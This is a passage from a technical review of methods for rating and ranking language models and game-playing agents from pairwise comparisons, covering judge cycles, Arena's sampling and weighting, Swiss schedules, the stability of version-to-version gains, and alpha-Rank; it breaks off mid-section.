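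A judge can produce fewer cycles and still be less accurate. Liu and colleagues tried four instructions with one judge, Qwen3-32B. The instruction with the lowest cycle rate (2.3 per cent) also had the lowest accuracy (76.8 per cent), and the one with the highest cycle rate (6.7 per cent) had the highest accuracy (85.7 per cent). Liu and colleagues explain that cautious instructions lead to more ties, and that tied pairs cannot be part of a cycle under their definition.

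They attribute most cycles to random error. Their mathematical model can't test that explanation because it assumes that the answers have a true order, but repeated judgements of the same answers could.

*Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (Huang, Sun and Yang, 2026) examined whether cycles are associated with ranking errors. GPT-5.2 reworded each of 80 questions, drawn from eight categories, in four ways, which made 400 versions including the originals. Twenty models answered each version, and two judges, GPT-5 and M-Prometheus-14B, compared all 190 pairs of answers. For each version, the study counted the cycles of three and four models and measured how far the ranking was from one based on Arena votes. With both judges, versions with more of these cycles tended to give rankings further from the Arena-based one.

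They then kept only the half of the versions in each category with the fewest short cycles. Averaged over the categories, the rank correlation with the Arena-based order rose from 0.86 to 0.89 with GPT-5 as the judge, and from 0.83 to 0.86 with M-Prometheus-14B. For each judge, five of the eight categories improved, while humanities and STEM got worse, sometimes slightly and sometimes clearly.

Huang and colleagues fitted Bradley-Terry ratings, counting a tie as half a win for each side. Because every pair met equally often, these ratings rank the models by score, as least squares would, so the result applies to both methods. It does not show that cycles cause the errors, because when the models' answers to a question are about equally good, the judgements will be nearly random, which produces both cycles and a poor ranking.

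The filter is also of little use for sparse schedules, because they contain few complete triads. Huang and colleagues describe earlier work on AlpacaEval, a sparse design that compares every model with a single reference model. Circular preferences made the AlpacaEval ranking depend on which model served as the reference. A schedule with a single reference model contains no loops, so its own results could not have revealed the problem.

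Cycles on single questions can also cancel out over many questions. In *HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026), nine models wrote jokes in response to the same prompts, and two language-model judges compared them. Neither judge produced a circular triad among the models once its judgements were added up over 300 prompts in one collection and 400 in another. The data of Huang and colleagues give a similar impression. With GPT-5 as the judge and no filtering, one rating per model predicted held-out judgements slightly better than each pair's own win rate did, although two of the eight categories showed clear signs that a single rating per model did not fit. Cycles among models that write text therefore seem to occur mostly in single judgements. Games between agents may be different, because one agent's strategy can exploit another's.

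### Least squares as a training reward

Liu and colleagues also used ratings to train a model, which allowed a rare comparison of the practical effects of HodgeRank and other ranking methods. During training, the model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge compares every pair, and a ranking method turns the judgements into a reward for each answer. Their own method first removes judgements that conflict with an approximate best order, then counts wins minus losses among the rest. They trained Qwen3-14B five times with each method's rewards and tested it on Arena-Hard, a collection of difficult prompts.

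| Reward | Arena-Hard score | Standard deviation over runs |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' method | 52.9 | 1.1 |
| HodgeRank | 52.5 | 1.0 |
| Elo | 52.0 | 1.1 |
| Win rate | 51.6 | 1.0 |
| Plackett-Luce, a relative of Bradley-Terry | 51.5 | 1.5 |
| Rank Centrality, based on a random walk | 49.9 | 0.8 |
| No training | 49.1 | 0.5 |

The first five methods scored too close together to distinguish with five runs each. The 0.9-point gap between HodgeRank and the win rate is also hard to attribute to least squares. When every pair is judged once, an answer's least-squares rating is its score divided by the number of answers, and its win rate, counting a tie as half a win, is a linear function of the same score. Training rescales the rewards for each prompt to the same average and spread, so the two methods should produce identical rewards. The gap must then come from the treatment of ties,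 another implementation detail, or chance. A test with some judgements missing could have distinguished the methods.

### Swiss schedules against a full round robin

All the schedules so far were random, complete or fixed in advance. Ajayi and Mitra also tested Swiss pairings, which depend on earlier results. Their round robin compared all 36 pairs of jokes for every prompt, while their Swiss schedules made 12 comparisons per prompt in three rounds, or 8 in two. In each case, they fitted Bradley-Terry ratings to all the judgements at once.

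Their published ranks make it possible to count how many pairs of models change order. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, the counts happen to be the same for both collections of prompts:

| Schedule | Share of all comparisons | Pairs of models in a different order | Kendall's τ with the round robin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Swiss rounds | 33% | 3 of 36 | 0.83 |
| Two Swiss rounds | 22% | 5 of 36 | 0.72 |

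First place and the last two places never changed, but some models in between moved a lot. On the 300 prompts, OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B was 78 Elo points behind the humour-trained model HumorGen-7B in the round robin, but finished ahead of it after three Swiss rounds. The 95 per cent intervals in the round robin were about 15 points either side of each rating. With a third of the data, they should widen to about 26 points either side, and chance should rarely shift the gap between two models by more than about 36 points.

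The schedule is therefore a likely cause. Letting early results decide later pairings can bias the ratings, as the example with four equal agents showed. Alternatively, the models' win rates may not fit a single scale, in which case the ratings depend on which models meet. Random pairings with the same number of comparisons would help separate these explanations.

Ajayi and Mitra recommend three Swiss rounds when a round robin costs too much, partly because the two judges then agreed as well as before on the 300 prompts (τ = 0.89). But agreement between judges is a poor test of a schedule, because both judges assess the same pairings and an error that comes from the pairings can affect them in the same way. On the other 400 prompts, the judges agreed perfectly after two rounds, although the first judge's ranking ordered five pairs differently from its own round-robin ranking.

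*PsychePass*, the test of language models as therapists, includes a smaller comparison of Swiss and round-robin schedules. Six models played 600 battles each in a Swiss tournament and 1,000 each in a round robin, and their final Elo ratings did not differ significantly between the two formats. This is a mild test because, at 200 battles per opponent, each model would still have met three of its five possible opponents in the Swiss tournament. A hundred agents with seven opponents each would leave far more results to infer.

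*DR-Arena* also used a Swiss schedule, for six agents that research questions on the web. Its ranking had a rank correlation of 0.94 with Arena's human-voted leaderboard for search models, with only fifth and sixth place swapped. This agreement supports the procedure as a whole, including the questions and the judge, but isolating the effect of the missing pairs would require a round robin on the same questions. Few pairs were missing, since four rounds let each agent meet up to four of its five possible opponents.

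## Observation of chatbot leaderboards

Several of these experiments used Arena's human-voted ranking as their standard of comparison, but Arena's votes cover the possible pairs of models incompletely and unevenly. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) introduced the site, which was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. Visitors choose between two answers and learn which models wrote them only after voting. Arena now has more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly users.

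Even a very large number of votes can leave many pairs of models with little data. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Only 2,650 of the 8,256 possible pairs had at least 50 votes that weren't ties.

None of the studies in this section fitted least-squares ratings to such votes, so any conclusion drawn from them about least squares is an inference. That inference depends on whether a problem comes from the schedule, the voters or the Bradley-Terry formula.

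### How Arena pairs models and fits ratings

Arena typically gives every public model the same chance of appearing, but adjusts the chances to protect the leaderboard and the visitors' experience. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the April version of Arena's policy, listed extra battles for new and leading models as examples. Companies can also test unreleased models anonymously. Every battle includes at least one public model, so two unreleased models never meet.

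Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from ordinary chats that it turns into battles. In these battles, voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that gave the earlier answers in the chat. Arena adds a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry fit, much as Massey adds home advantage to least squares.

Popular models would dominate a plain fit, so Arena gives each battle a weight. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, describe the method as choosing the ratings that maximise

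Σ (1/P) × log(probability of the observed result)

where P is the probability that Arena selects that pair. If A has met B 1,000 times and C 10 times, each vote between A and C counts a hundred times as much as one between A and B.

When every pair has met, this weighting gives all pairs the same total weight, as in a round robin. Bradley-Terry and least squares then both rank the models by their average result against all the others. Switching to least squares with the same weights would therefore leave Arena's order unchanged, apart from the effect of the extra terms for bias and style.

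Weighting cannot make up for a pair that has never met, such as a retired model and one released two generations later. Arena says its scores stay unbiased however it sets the sampling probabilities. That is true if every pair has some chance of meeting, or if one number per model is enough to describe the votes. Otherwise the ratings still depend on the schedule, and so would least-squares ratings. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) also defines its target by giving every pair equal weight, so the target stays the same when the pairing policy changes.

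The weights make the ratings less precise. In the example with A, B and C, counting the two opponents equally instead of counting all 1,010 votes equally makes the standard error of A's average result about five times as large. The weights protect against the possibility that one number per model isn't enough. If it is enough, Arena loses this precision without any benefit.

### Intervals and rank spreads

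Arena used to calculate its 95 per cent intervals by bootstrapping, or refitting the ratings to many random resamples of the votes. In July 2025 it replaced this with a formula based on the central limit theorem, which gave nearly the same intervals with far less computing. The new weights, introduced at the same time, made the intervals wider. Least squares has a similar formula, so a switch would bring no advantage here.

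Arena uses the intervals to give each model a range of possible ranks. A model's best rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of its own.

In the example published with *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's code for its leaderboard, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro leads with a rating of 1,124 and an interval from 1,118 to 1,131. An earlier preview of the same model is second with 1,098 and a wider interval, from 1,082 to 1,114. Among the ten models listed, four lower-rated ones have intervals that overlap the preview's, so its possible ranks run from second to sixth. These ranges reflect chance in the votes, but not the possibility that different opponents would have led to different ratings.

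### Two votes out of 57,477

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ratings exactly. The reversals they report are therefore real, but the search can miss smaller sets of votes that would also change the leader.

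| Data | Votes or matches | Removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena, language-model judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Webdev Arena, human voters | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, expert voters | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

In the first row, removing two votes put one version of OpenAI's GPT-4 ahead of another. The version that moved up had lost both votes, to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

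The result is less alarming than it sounds. Suppose a model has 5,000 votes, mostly against close rivals. Removing two surprising losses raises its rating by about 0.3 Elo points, while the standard error of the rating is about 5. The two versions must therefore have been almost level, so their order meant little even with every vote included. But Huang and colleagues also found that removing a few votes could make a model lose its sole first place even in rankings that took the intervals into account.

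They suggest that MT-bench is more stable because it uses expert voters and carefully designed questions. It also has only six models, and wider gaps between models make any ranking harder to change.

The main cause is therefore the close race, together with a few odd votes. Least squares would not remove either, and it could make the odd votes more influential. Under Bradley-Terry, a loss to a much weaker model pulls a rating down at most twice as hard as a loss to an equal. Under least squares, the pull keeps growing with the gap, reaching 3.3 times as hard at a lead of 800 Elo points on the straight line. Soft Condorcet limits the penalty for an upset, so it should suit this problem better than Bradley-Terry or least squares.

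### Four rating methods on uneven and even schedules

Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking Unraveled*, tested four rating methods on two sets of human votes. The first had 244,978 Arena votes on 57 models, with 954 to 30,416 votes per model. The second, SLAM, had 2,858 votes on 11 models, with 501 to 529 per model.

They tested Bradley-Terry ratings, Elo ratings updated after every vote, Glicko and a Markov chain. Glicko resembles Elo but also records each rating's uncertainty, which shrinks as the model plays. The Markov chain method ranks models by how often imaginary walkers visit them. The walkers move between models, usually towards the winner of a randomly chosen match.

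Daynauth and colleagues fitted each method to three quarters of the votes, then compared the win counts it predicted for the remaining quarter with the actual counts. A prediction score of 1 would be perfect. The table also gives the rank correlation with plain win rates.

| Method | Prediction score, Arena | Prediction score, SLAM | Correlation with win rate, Arena | Correlation with win rate, SLAM |
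|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Glicko | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Markov chain | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

On the even schedule, the methods predicted equally well and nearly all agreed with the win rates. *DashArena* (2026), a comparison of eight models that build interactive dashboards, gives a similar result. Plain win rates, Bradley-Terry, and a version of Bradley-Terry with a bell curve instead of a logistic curve all produced the same order. Least squares ranks by score in a round robin, so it should change the rankings little or not at all in either case.

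Daynauth and colleagues attribute Bradley-Terry's lower score on the uneven schedule to the unequal numbers of matches. They say the formula overestimates strong models such as GPT-4 Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. This explanation is doubtful because maximum-likelihood Bradley-Terry ratings make each model's expected number of wins equal to its actual number in the votes used for the fit. With so many votes and a random split, the predicted number of wins for GPT-4 Turbo in the remaining quarter should also be close to the actual number. The overestimate may instead come from leaving ties out of the fit but counting them as matches in the prediction, which would make the predicted number of wins too high.

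They also counted how often each ranking kept the order of three models when the first had beaten the second and the second had beaten the third. On the Arena votes, Bradley-Terry did best with 77 per cent, compared with 68 for Elo, 57 for Glicko and 51 for the Markov chain, although another method made the best predictions.

Daynauth and colleagues recommend Glicko for large, uneven schedules because it rates models with few matches cautiously. *AnyRank* (2026), a study of programs that control robots, found that Bradley-Terry ranked some programs with few trials highly, although the evidence could not separate many of them from the others. The study's own method leaves such programs unordered.

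Plain least squares would not solve the problem of newcomers, but Colley's imaginary ties would help. Least squares could also predict less accurately than Bradley-Terry on a schedule with many mismatches.

### The dispute over sampling and retirement

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) made the strongest criticism of Arena's schedule in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Several of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They combined public data on two million battles with battles they collected from the site between January and March 2025.

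A model's sampling rate is the share of a day's battles that it takes part in. "The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that the highest observed rates were 34 per cent for models from Google and OpenAI, 22 per cent for xAI and 3.3 per cent for Reka, a smaller company. It also found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, whereas the official list of retired models had 47 names. This affected 88 per cent of models with downloadable weights and 80 per cent of proprietary ones.

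Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, because visitors want good answers. It disputed several figures, such as the share of open models, but promised to mark retired models clearly. It now keeps a public list of them.

Under Bradley-Terry or least squares, unequal sampling makes some ratings more precise than others. It does not by itself favour any model, as long as a single rating per model is enough to describe the votes.

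Retiring a model can distort the rankings more. Singh and colleagues simulated four models in 1,000 battles mostly on one kind of task, followed by 1,000 mostly on another. Withdrawing model D after the first phase changed the order of all four. Model B beat D 90 per cent of the time on the first kind of task but only 20 per cent on the second. If both kinds were equally common, B would beat D 55 per cent of the time, but the votes from before D's withdrawal suggest a figure much closer to 90.

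The error comes from the schedule and the change in tasks, so least squares would produce it too. The simulation was realistic in one respect, since the questions on Arena do change. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of questions in languages other than English rose from 24 to 44 per cent. A fairer comparison between old and new models would use votes on the same kinds of question.

In a second simulation, seven models with known strengths played 2,000 battles. The ratings gave the correct order when all pairs could meet, but the last four places were wrong when Singh and colleagues restricted the pairings so that the comparison graph split into disconnected parts. Least squares would do no better, since neither method has a unique solution on such a graph.

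The simulation does not show that Arena's real graph had become disconnected. Arena stops collecting votes on a retired model but keeps its old battles in the fit, because they still help to rate other models. The greater danger is that old and new models remain connected through only a few battles, or through battles on outdated questions.

### Private tests and the luckiest result

Singh and colleagues also objected that companies could test several unreleased versions and publish only the best result. They counted 27 such versions from Meta before it released its Llama 4 models. To show the role of luck, they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052. Four other models were rated between them.

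Arena answered that these ratings were within the expected error. The standard error of the difference was about 15 points, so a gap of 17 points is ordinary. But a company that can choose between the two ratings will publish the higher one, 1,069.

The two sides disagree about how large this advantage is. Arena estimates about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, which is roughly what luck alone would produce. If about a third of the votes are ties, each rating has a standard error of about 5 points, and the luckiest of 50 equally good models will be rated about 2.25 standard errors too high on average, or about 11 points. Singh and colleagues found gains of 50 to 100 points in simulations, but they assumed that the versions differed in quality, so part of the gain comes from the company finding a better model.

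New votes help, and Arena now marks the score of a model it tested before release as preliminary until enough of them have come in. Changing the formula would not help, since a company could pick the luckiest least-squares rating just as easily.

### When the voters do not fit one scale

Arena's votes also depart from the Bradley-Terry model in ways unrelated to the schedule. Bakshi and colleagues compared votes between related models with predictions based on those models' results against other opponents. Meta's Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7 per cent of their 7,797 battles that did not end in a tie, whereas the two models' results against common opponents implied only 60.3 per cent.

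Across the whole data set, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as predicted between versions of the same model, and 1.26 times between models of different sizes from the same generation. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that voters compare near-copies on the few details that differ, so a small advantage decides more votes. When they counted ties as half a win for each side, as Arena does, the factors fell to 1.19 and 1.10.

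Correcting for this hardly changed Arena's order, because each model also has many unrelated opponents. The correction could matter more on a sparse schedule. Direct votes put Llama 3 70B about 105 Elo points above Llama 3 8B, compared with 73 through common opponents. If the smaller model had met only its larger relative, its rating would be about 32 points too low relative to the rest of the field. Least squares would have the same problem, since it also assumes that a rating gap predicts the same result whether or not the two models are related.

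Voters also disagree with each other. Haghtalab and colleagues give an example with six models, which 60 per cent of users rank from a to f and the other 40 per cent from f to a. They then describe a second population, with more varied tastes, that produces the same 60–40 result for every pair of models. Bradley-Terry ranks the models from a to f in both cases, and least squares would too, because the paired results are identical. In the second population, every user's favourite is among the top three, but in the first, those three are the least favourite models of 40 per cent of users. Telling the two populations apart requires knowing which votes came from the same user.

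### Methods built for sparse votes

Choosing better pairings is a more promising way to address gaps in the schedule than devising a new rating formula. The founders of Arena proposed a rule that favours pairs for which one more vote would most reduce the uncertainty in the win rate. If two pairs are equally unpredictable but one has 10 votes and the other 1,000, the rule picks the pair with 10 votes about 930 times as often. Singh and colleagues saw no sign that Arena was using the rule in 2025 and recommended that it do so.

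Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fewer Battles, More Gain*, choose pairs by Fisher information, which measures how much a match is expected to reveal about the ratings. For Bradley-Terry, the information matrix is the Laplacian with each match multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is one side's chance of winning. They consider two goals:

- *A-optimality* makes the variances of the ratings as small as possible on average.
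- *D-optimality* makes the determinant of the information matrix as large as possible, which reduces the joint uncertainty of all the ratings.

The second goal leads to the rule that Liusie and colleagues derived for language-model judges. Liu and colleagues report that, on both simulated and real data, their method needed fewer battles than existing methods to produce reliable ratings. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) applies the same two goals to a limited number of votes without assuming the Bradley-Terry formula.

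*Inclusion Arena* (2025), a platform that collects votes inside everyday apps, uses a simpler rule that pairs models with close current ratings. The paper analyzes how the total variance depends on the largest rating gap allowed. If that limit were too small, the schedule would become a chain in which each model meets only those rated closest to it.

Least squares should benefit from these schedules too, especially from avoiding mismatches. But rules that use current ratings carry the same risk of bias as Swiss pairings.

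Another approach is to share information between tasks. Ranking models separately for each task divides the votes into small groups, and many pairs of models may have no votes on a given task. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026) arranges the ratings in a table with a row for each task and a column for each model. It assumes that the table has low rank, meaning that every row is a mixture of the same few patterns. One pattern might represent general ability and another strength in programming.

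With 20 tasks and 100 models, separate rankings require 1,980 numbers, because each task has 99 independent rating differences. If two patterns shared across tasks are enough to explain the ratings, 234 numbers describe the whole table, and votes on one task help to rate models on the others. The method allows for uneven numbers of votes, but its theory requires every task and every pair to have some chance of appearing. It therefore doesn't cover pairs in which one model was retired before the other arrived.

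The saving comes from the shared patterns, not from the Bradley-Terry formula used within each task, so an evaluator could impose the same patterns on least-squares ratings and expect a similar benefit. Either way, a model that is better at one task than the patterns predict would be rated too low on that task unless it had enough votes there to show its strength.

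## Observation of game-playing agents and successive model versions

Circular results are more likely among game-playing agents than among chatbots on Arena, because the agents compete directly rather than for a voter's preference. Successive versions of one agent can also produce circular results if each new version mainly learns to beat the previous one.

### Ninety-three loops in Gomoku

In *Who is a Better Player*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models play five games: chess, Reversi, noughts and crosses, Gomoku (five in a row on a large board) and a free-style game whose rules the two models negotiated first. Every pair met three times in each game. For each pair, the researchers drew an arrow from the winner of the best of three to the loser, or no arrow for a tie. They counted loops of arrows with a depth-first search, which follows arrows from player to player and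 records a loop when it returns to a player already on its path.

| Game | Loops reported | Players in the longest loop |
|---|---|---|
| Gomoku | 93 | 17 |
| Free-style | 93 | 19 |
| Reversi | 79 | 17 |
| Noughts and crosses | 79 | 19 |
| Chess | 8 | 6 |

Zhou and colleagues take the high counts as a sign that a model's ability doesn't carry over from one opponent to another. But they don't say which loops they counted, and 93 can't be all of them. Gomoku had practically no ties, and without ties, 17 players joined in one loop must form at least 120 loops of various lengths. The search may have recorded only some of them.

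A rough check is to apply Kendall and Babington Smith's formula to the average number of wins per round robin. This gives about 105 circular triads for Gomoku and almost 300 for Reversi, though averaging over three round robins makes both figures somewhat too high. The maximum for 20 players is 330, and coin tosses would give 285 on average, so Gomoku results were far from random. Reversi has more circular triads by this estimate but a lower reported loop count, so the loop count is evidently a poor measure of circularity.

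The low count for chess may only reflect its many ties. Roughly 70 per cent of the games ended in ties, often because positions repeated. If 30 per cent of pairs had a winner, only about 31 of the 1,140 triads would be complete, and random results would make about 8 of those circular.

Luck also has a large effect when each pair plays only three games. A player that wins 60 per cent of games against an opponent loses a best-of-three match about 35 per cent of the time. Many of the loops could therefore disappear if the pairs played more games.

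### Cycles among trained agents

*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) cites reports of cycles in the video games StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Age of Empires II, and describes chess, shogi and Go as mostly free of them. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) summarises earlier work that compared many real games to a spinning top, with many cycles among players of medium skill, few among weak players and fewer still among the strongest. If this also holds for language-model agents, the top of a ranking should be more trustworthy than the middle.

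An agent's rating can also depend on which other agents are rated. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of agents trained to play board games, reports that the Elo ratings of fixed agents could vary significantly when the set of rated agents changed. If one number per agent fully described the results, the gaps between fixed agents' ratings would change only by chance.

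One remedy is to give each agent two numbers, u and v. In what Bertrand and colleagues call a disc game, the log-odds that i beats j are

uᵢvⱼ − vᵢuⱼ

If every v is 1, this is uᵢ − uⱼ, the Bradley-Terry model. The two numbers can also describe rock-paper-scissors. If each agent is a point with coordinates u and v, three agents spaced equally around a circle centred on the origin each beat one neighbour and lose to the other by the same log-odds. If all three points move far enough in the same direction, the origin ends up outside the triangle they form, and the cycle disappears. Bertrand and colleagues prove that, in general, a single cycle runs through all the agents if the origin lies inside the smallest convex shape around the points, and the agents have a consistent order if it lies outside.

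Bertrand and colleagues also prove that any complete table of log-odds is a sum of disc games, at most one of which has a consistent order. They describe a related 2018 approach by Balduzzi and co-authors, which first adds up each player's log-odds against all opponents, then represents what is left as disc games. In a round robin, this sum divided by the number of players is the least-squares rating, so least squares can serve as the first layer of a model that also describes cycles.

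Bertrand and colleagues report that the disc game predicts much better than Elo on tables of real game results. However, it has more free numbers to fit, so it needs more data. For a hundred agents, one rating each requires 99 free numbers and one disc game requires 197. If only 350 pairs have met, switching from ratings to the disc game reduces the number of independent checks on the model from 251 to 153.

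### When each version plays its predecessor

Training against recent versions can itself produce cycles, because an agent may learn to beat the latest version while losing its defence against an older one. Bertrand and colleagues cite a 2019 StarCraft II study by Vinyals and others, which found that agents trained by playing themselves were more prone to this kind of forgetting. To avoid such cycles, Vinyals and co-authors trained new agents against all previous players in a league.

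A developer that tests each version only against its predecessor could easily miss this problem. Suppose there are five versions, and each wins 60 per cent of 400 games against the one before. That is a gain of 70 Elo points at each step, or 282 in total, which implies that the fifth version should beat the first 84 per cent of the time. The developer now plays 400 games between those two, and the fifth version wins only 70 per cent, a lead of 147 points. There are four possible explanations for the missing 135 points:

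- **Noise.** Errors accumulate along a chain. With 400 games per match, the standard error of the discrepancy is about 40 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 40 games per match it would be about 127 points, and chance could easily explain the gap.
- **Selection.** Noise makes the sum too low as often as too high, unless the developer keeps only versions that win their test. Suppose that new candidates are no better than their predecessors. In a match of 400 games, about half will still come out ahead, by 14 points on average. After ten such releases, the summed gains would be about 140 points without any improvement. Playing a fresh match after accepting a version gives an unbiased estimate of its gain.
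- **Specialisation.** Each version may have learned to exploit its predecessor in ways that don't work against the first version. More games between neighbours would only confirm the misleading gains.
- **The wrong curve.** Even without cycles, log-odds need not add up. Bertrand and colleagues show that Elo can then rank a player above one that usually beats it, as least squares did in an earlier example.

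Matches against outside opponents help identify specialisation. If the first and fifth versions play the same varied field and the fifth again leads by about 150 points, the gains against predecessors probably did not carry over to other opponents.

The discrepancy can't be detected from the chain alone. The direct match between the first and fifth versions closes the loop. Least squares on the log odds, with equal weights, then spreads the 135 points equally over the five matches and puts the fifth version 174 points ahead of the first. This is a reasonable compromise if the discrepancy is noise. If it comes from specialisation, the fitted rating difference is wrong for every match, and the developer should report the direct result separately.

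Comparing versions on different tasks causes a further problem. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kaggle's Game Arena now rates 39 models in ten games. A new version meets the whole field instead of only its predecessor. The table gives the ratings of five successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, with a separate zero point for each column.

| Version | All games | Chess | Checkers | Lines of Action |
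|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 147 | 50 | 885 | 380 |
| Opus 4.7 | 122 | 284 | 946 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 178 | 622 | 1,075 | 405 |
| Opus 5 | 248 | 693 | 1,162 | 822 |
| Opus 5.5 | 226 | 976 | 1,109 | 608 |

Opus improved at chess with every release, but Opus 4.7 came last of 39 models at Lines of Action, a board game in which players try to connect their pieces. If a developer had compared 4.7 with 4.6 at chess and 4.8 with 4.7 at Lines of Action, the gains would have added up to 639 points. But 4.8 was only 571 points better than 4.6 at chess and 25 points better at Lines of Action. A developer who adds up gains across successive versions therefore needs to use the same mixture of tasks at every step.

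These ratings can't show whether direct matches between distant versions agree with the summed gains. Each column comes from a single Bradley-Terry fit, so the differences within it always add up. Testing for specialisation requires the match results for each pair of versions.

### α-Rank and missing results

Game theorists have tried to rank agents without assuming that one number describes each of them. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) studies α-Rank, a method based on models of evolution. In the simplest case, a two-player game in which both sides have the same options, a walker stands at one agent, picks another at random, and moves there if that agent beats the current one on average. Moves to an agent that loses to the current one are possible but extremely rare. The agents where the walker spends the most time rank highest.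 In games with more players or different roles, the walker moves between line-ups, changing one player at a time.

In the full round robin of the five invented agents, Auk, Bittern and Crane form a circular triad and all beat Dove and Egret. Under α-Rank, the walker spends a third of its time at each of the first three and almost none at the other two. Least squares rates the first three at 0.4 each, Dove at −0.4 and Egret at −0.8. Both methods put the circular agents level, but only least squares clearly separates Dove from Egret. In this form, α-Rank also treats beating an opponent 51 per cent of the time the same as beating it 99 per cent of the time.

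Because only the direction of each result matters, a single missing match can greatly change each agent's share of the walker's time. Suppose Auk has beaten Bittern and Bittern has beaten Crane, but Auk and Crane have not met. If Auk would beat Crane, the walker spends almost all its time at Auk. If Crane would win, it spends a third of its time at each agent. Auk's share could therefore be anywhere from a third to almost all, and Bittern's and Crane's shares could each be anywhere from almost zero to a third. Rowland and colleagues show how to calculate such ranges from the uncertainty in each result. Least squares would rate the three at 1, 0 and −1 in either case, as with the broken triad earlier.

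Settling every comparison takes many games. Rowland and colleagues prove that α-Rank finds the right order with probability at least 1 − δ if each line-up plays more than

8M² ln(2|S|K/δ) / Δ²

games. Here M is the largest possible payoff, |S| is the number of line-ups, K is the number of players in a game, and Δ is the smallest difference between two agents' average results against the same opponents. Take 20 agents in a two-player game, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If Δ is 0.1, or five percentage points in the win rate, a 95 per cent guarantee requires about 8,300 games for each of 400 ordered pairings, or 3.3 million in total.

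An organiser rarely knows Δ, so Rowland and colleagues also propose an adaptive method. It keeps a list of unsettled comparisons, schedules more games for those, and removes a comparison once the two confidence intervals no longer overlap. This avoids wasting games on clear cases, but it provides no information about pairs that never meet. If two average results are equal, the method might never settle their comparison.

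*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) points out that with Nash averaging, another game-theoretic method, adding a copy of an agent doesn't change the ratings, whereas adding a second version of Crane changed the least-squares order in an earlier example. This would be useful when developers enter several similar versions. But Rowland and colleagues note that Nash averaging assumes exact results and applies only to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

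The method that Bertrand and colleagues propose fits the disc numbers to the results of pairs that have met, then uses them to predict the missing results. In the model of Okahara and colleagues, matches between other pairs gave hardly any information about the circular part of a missing result. Describing each agent with two numbers makes such inferences possible, because its results against some opponents help to locate its point on the disc. The accuracy of the predictions depends on how closely the agents' cycles follow the disc pattern.

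### Sixty-one agents and 1,494 games

Some data sets have far too many gaps for any of these methods to rank the agents game by game. In *Towards a Characterisation of Monte-Carlo Tree Search Performance in Different Games*, Soemers, Bams and colleagues (2024) studied 61 agents in 1,494 games. Sixty of the agents used Monte-Carlo tree search, which chooses a move by simulating how the game might continue. They covered every combination of four ways of choosing which moves to explore, three settings for how widely to explore and five ways of simulating the rest of the game. The other agent played at random.

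Even if every game had only two players, a complete schedule would contain about 2.7 million pairings. Soemers and colleagues scheduled a small sample of these and completed about a tenth of that sample, producing 268,386 plays in roughly 500,000 hours of processor time. For their analysis they removed games that were not two-player contests, matches between identical agents and matches against the random player. That left 118,205 plays in 1,376 games, or about 86 per game. A two-player pairing normally ran for 20 plays, so each game had results for only about four pairs of agents on average, while connecting 60 agents takes at least 59 pairs.

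Least squares therefore has no unique solution for a typical game in this collection. Pooling all the games would provide enough links, but different pairs would then have met in different games, which causes the same problem as giving each pair different questions.

Soemers and colleagues trained models to predict each result instead of computing ratings. The models used the design of the two agents and up to 673 features of the game, such as whether it involves chance. On a scale from −1 to 1, the best model's predictions for unseen games were off by 0.43 on average, compared with 0.59 for always guessing the overall mean.

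Using the agents' design could let least squares work with fewer matches. If an agent's rating is the sum of one number for each of its three components, 9 free numbers, rather than 59, describe all 60 agents. Two agents that have never met can then be compared through other agents that share their components. The same idea could suit language-model agents that combine a few models with a few sets of tools. It would fail where a component helps one agent and harms another.

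### How current competitions pair and rate agents

When Google announced Game Arena in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, it promised a ranking in which every pair of models would play over a hundred matches. That became too expensive as more models joined. By November 2026, the platform had run 147,015 matches among 39 models, compared with a full quota of 384,200 for the same pairs. Plomecka and colleagues put the cost of the matches played at $1.44 million and the cost of the full quota at $3.81 million.

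The saving comes from a scheduler that works separately in each game:

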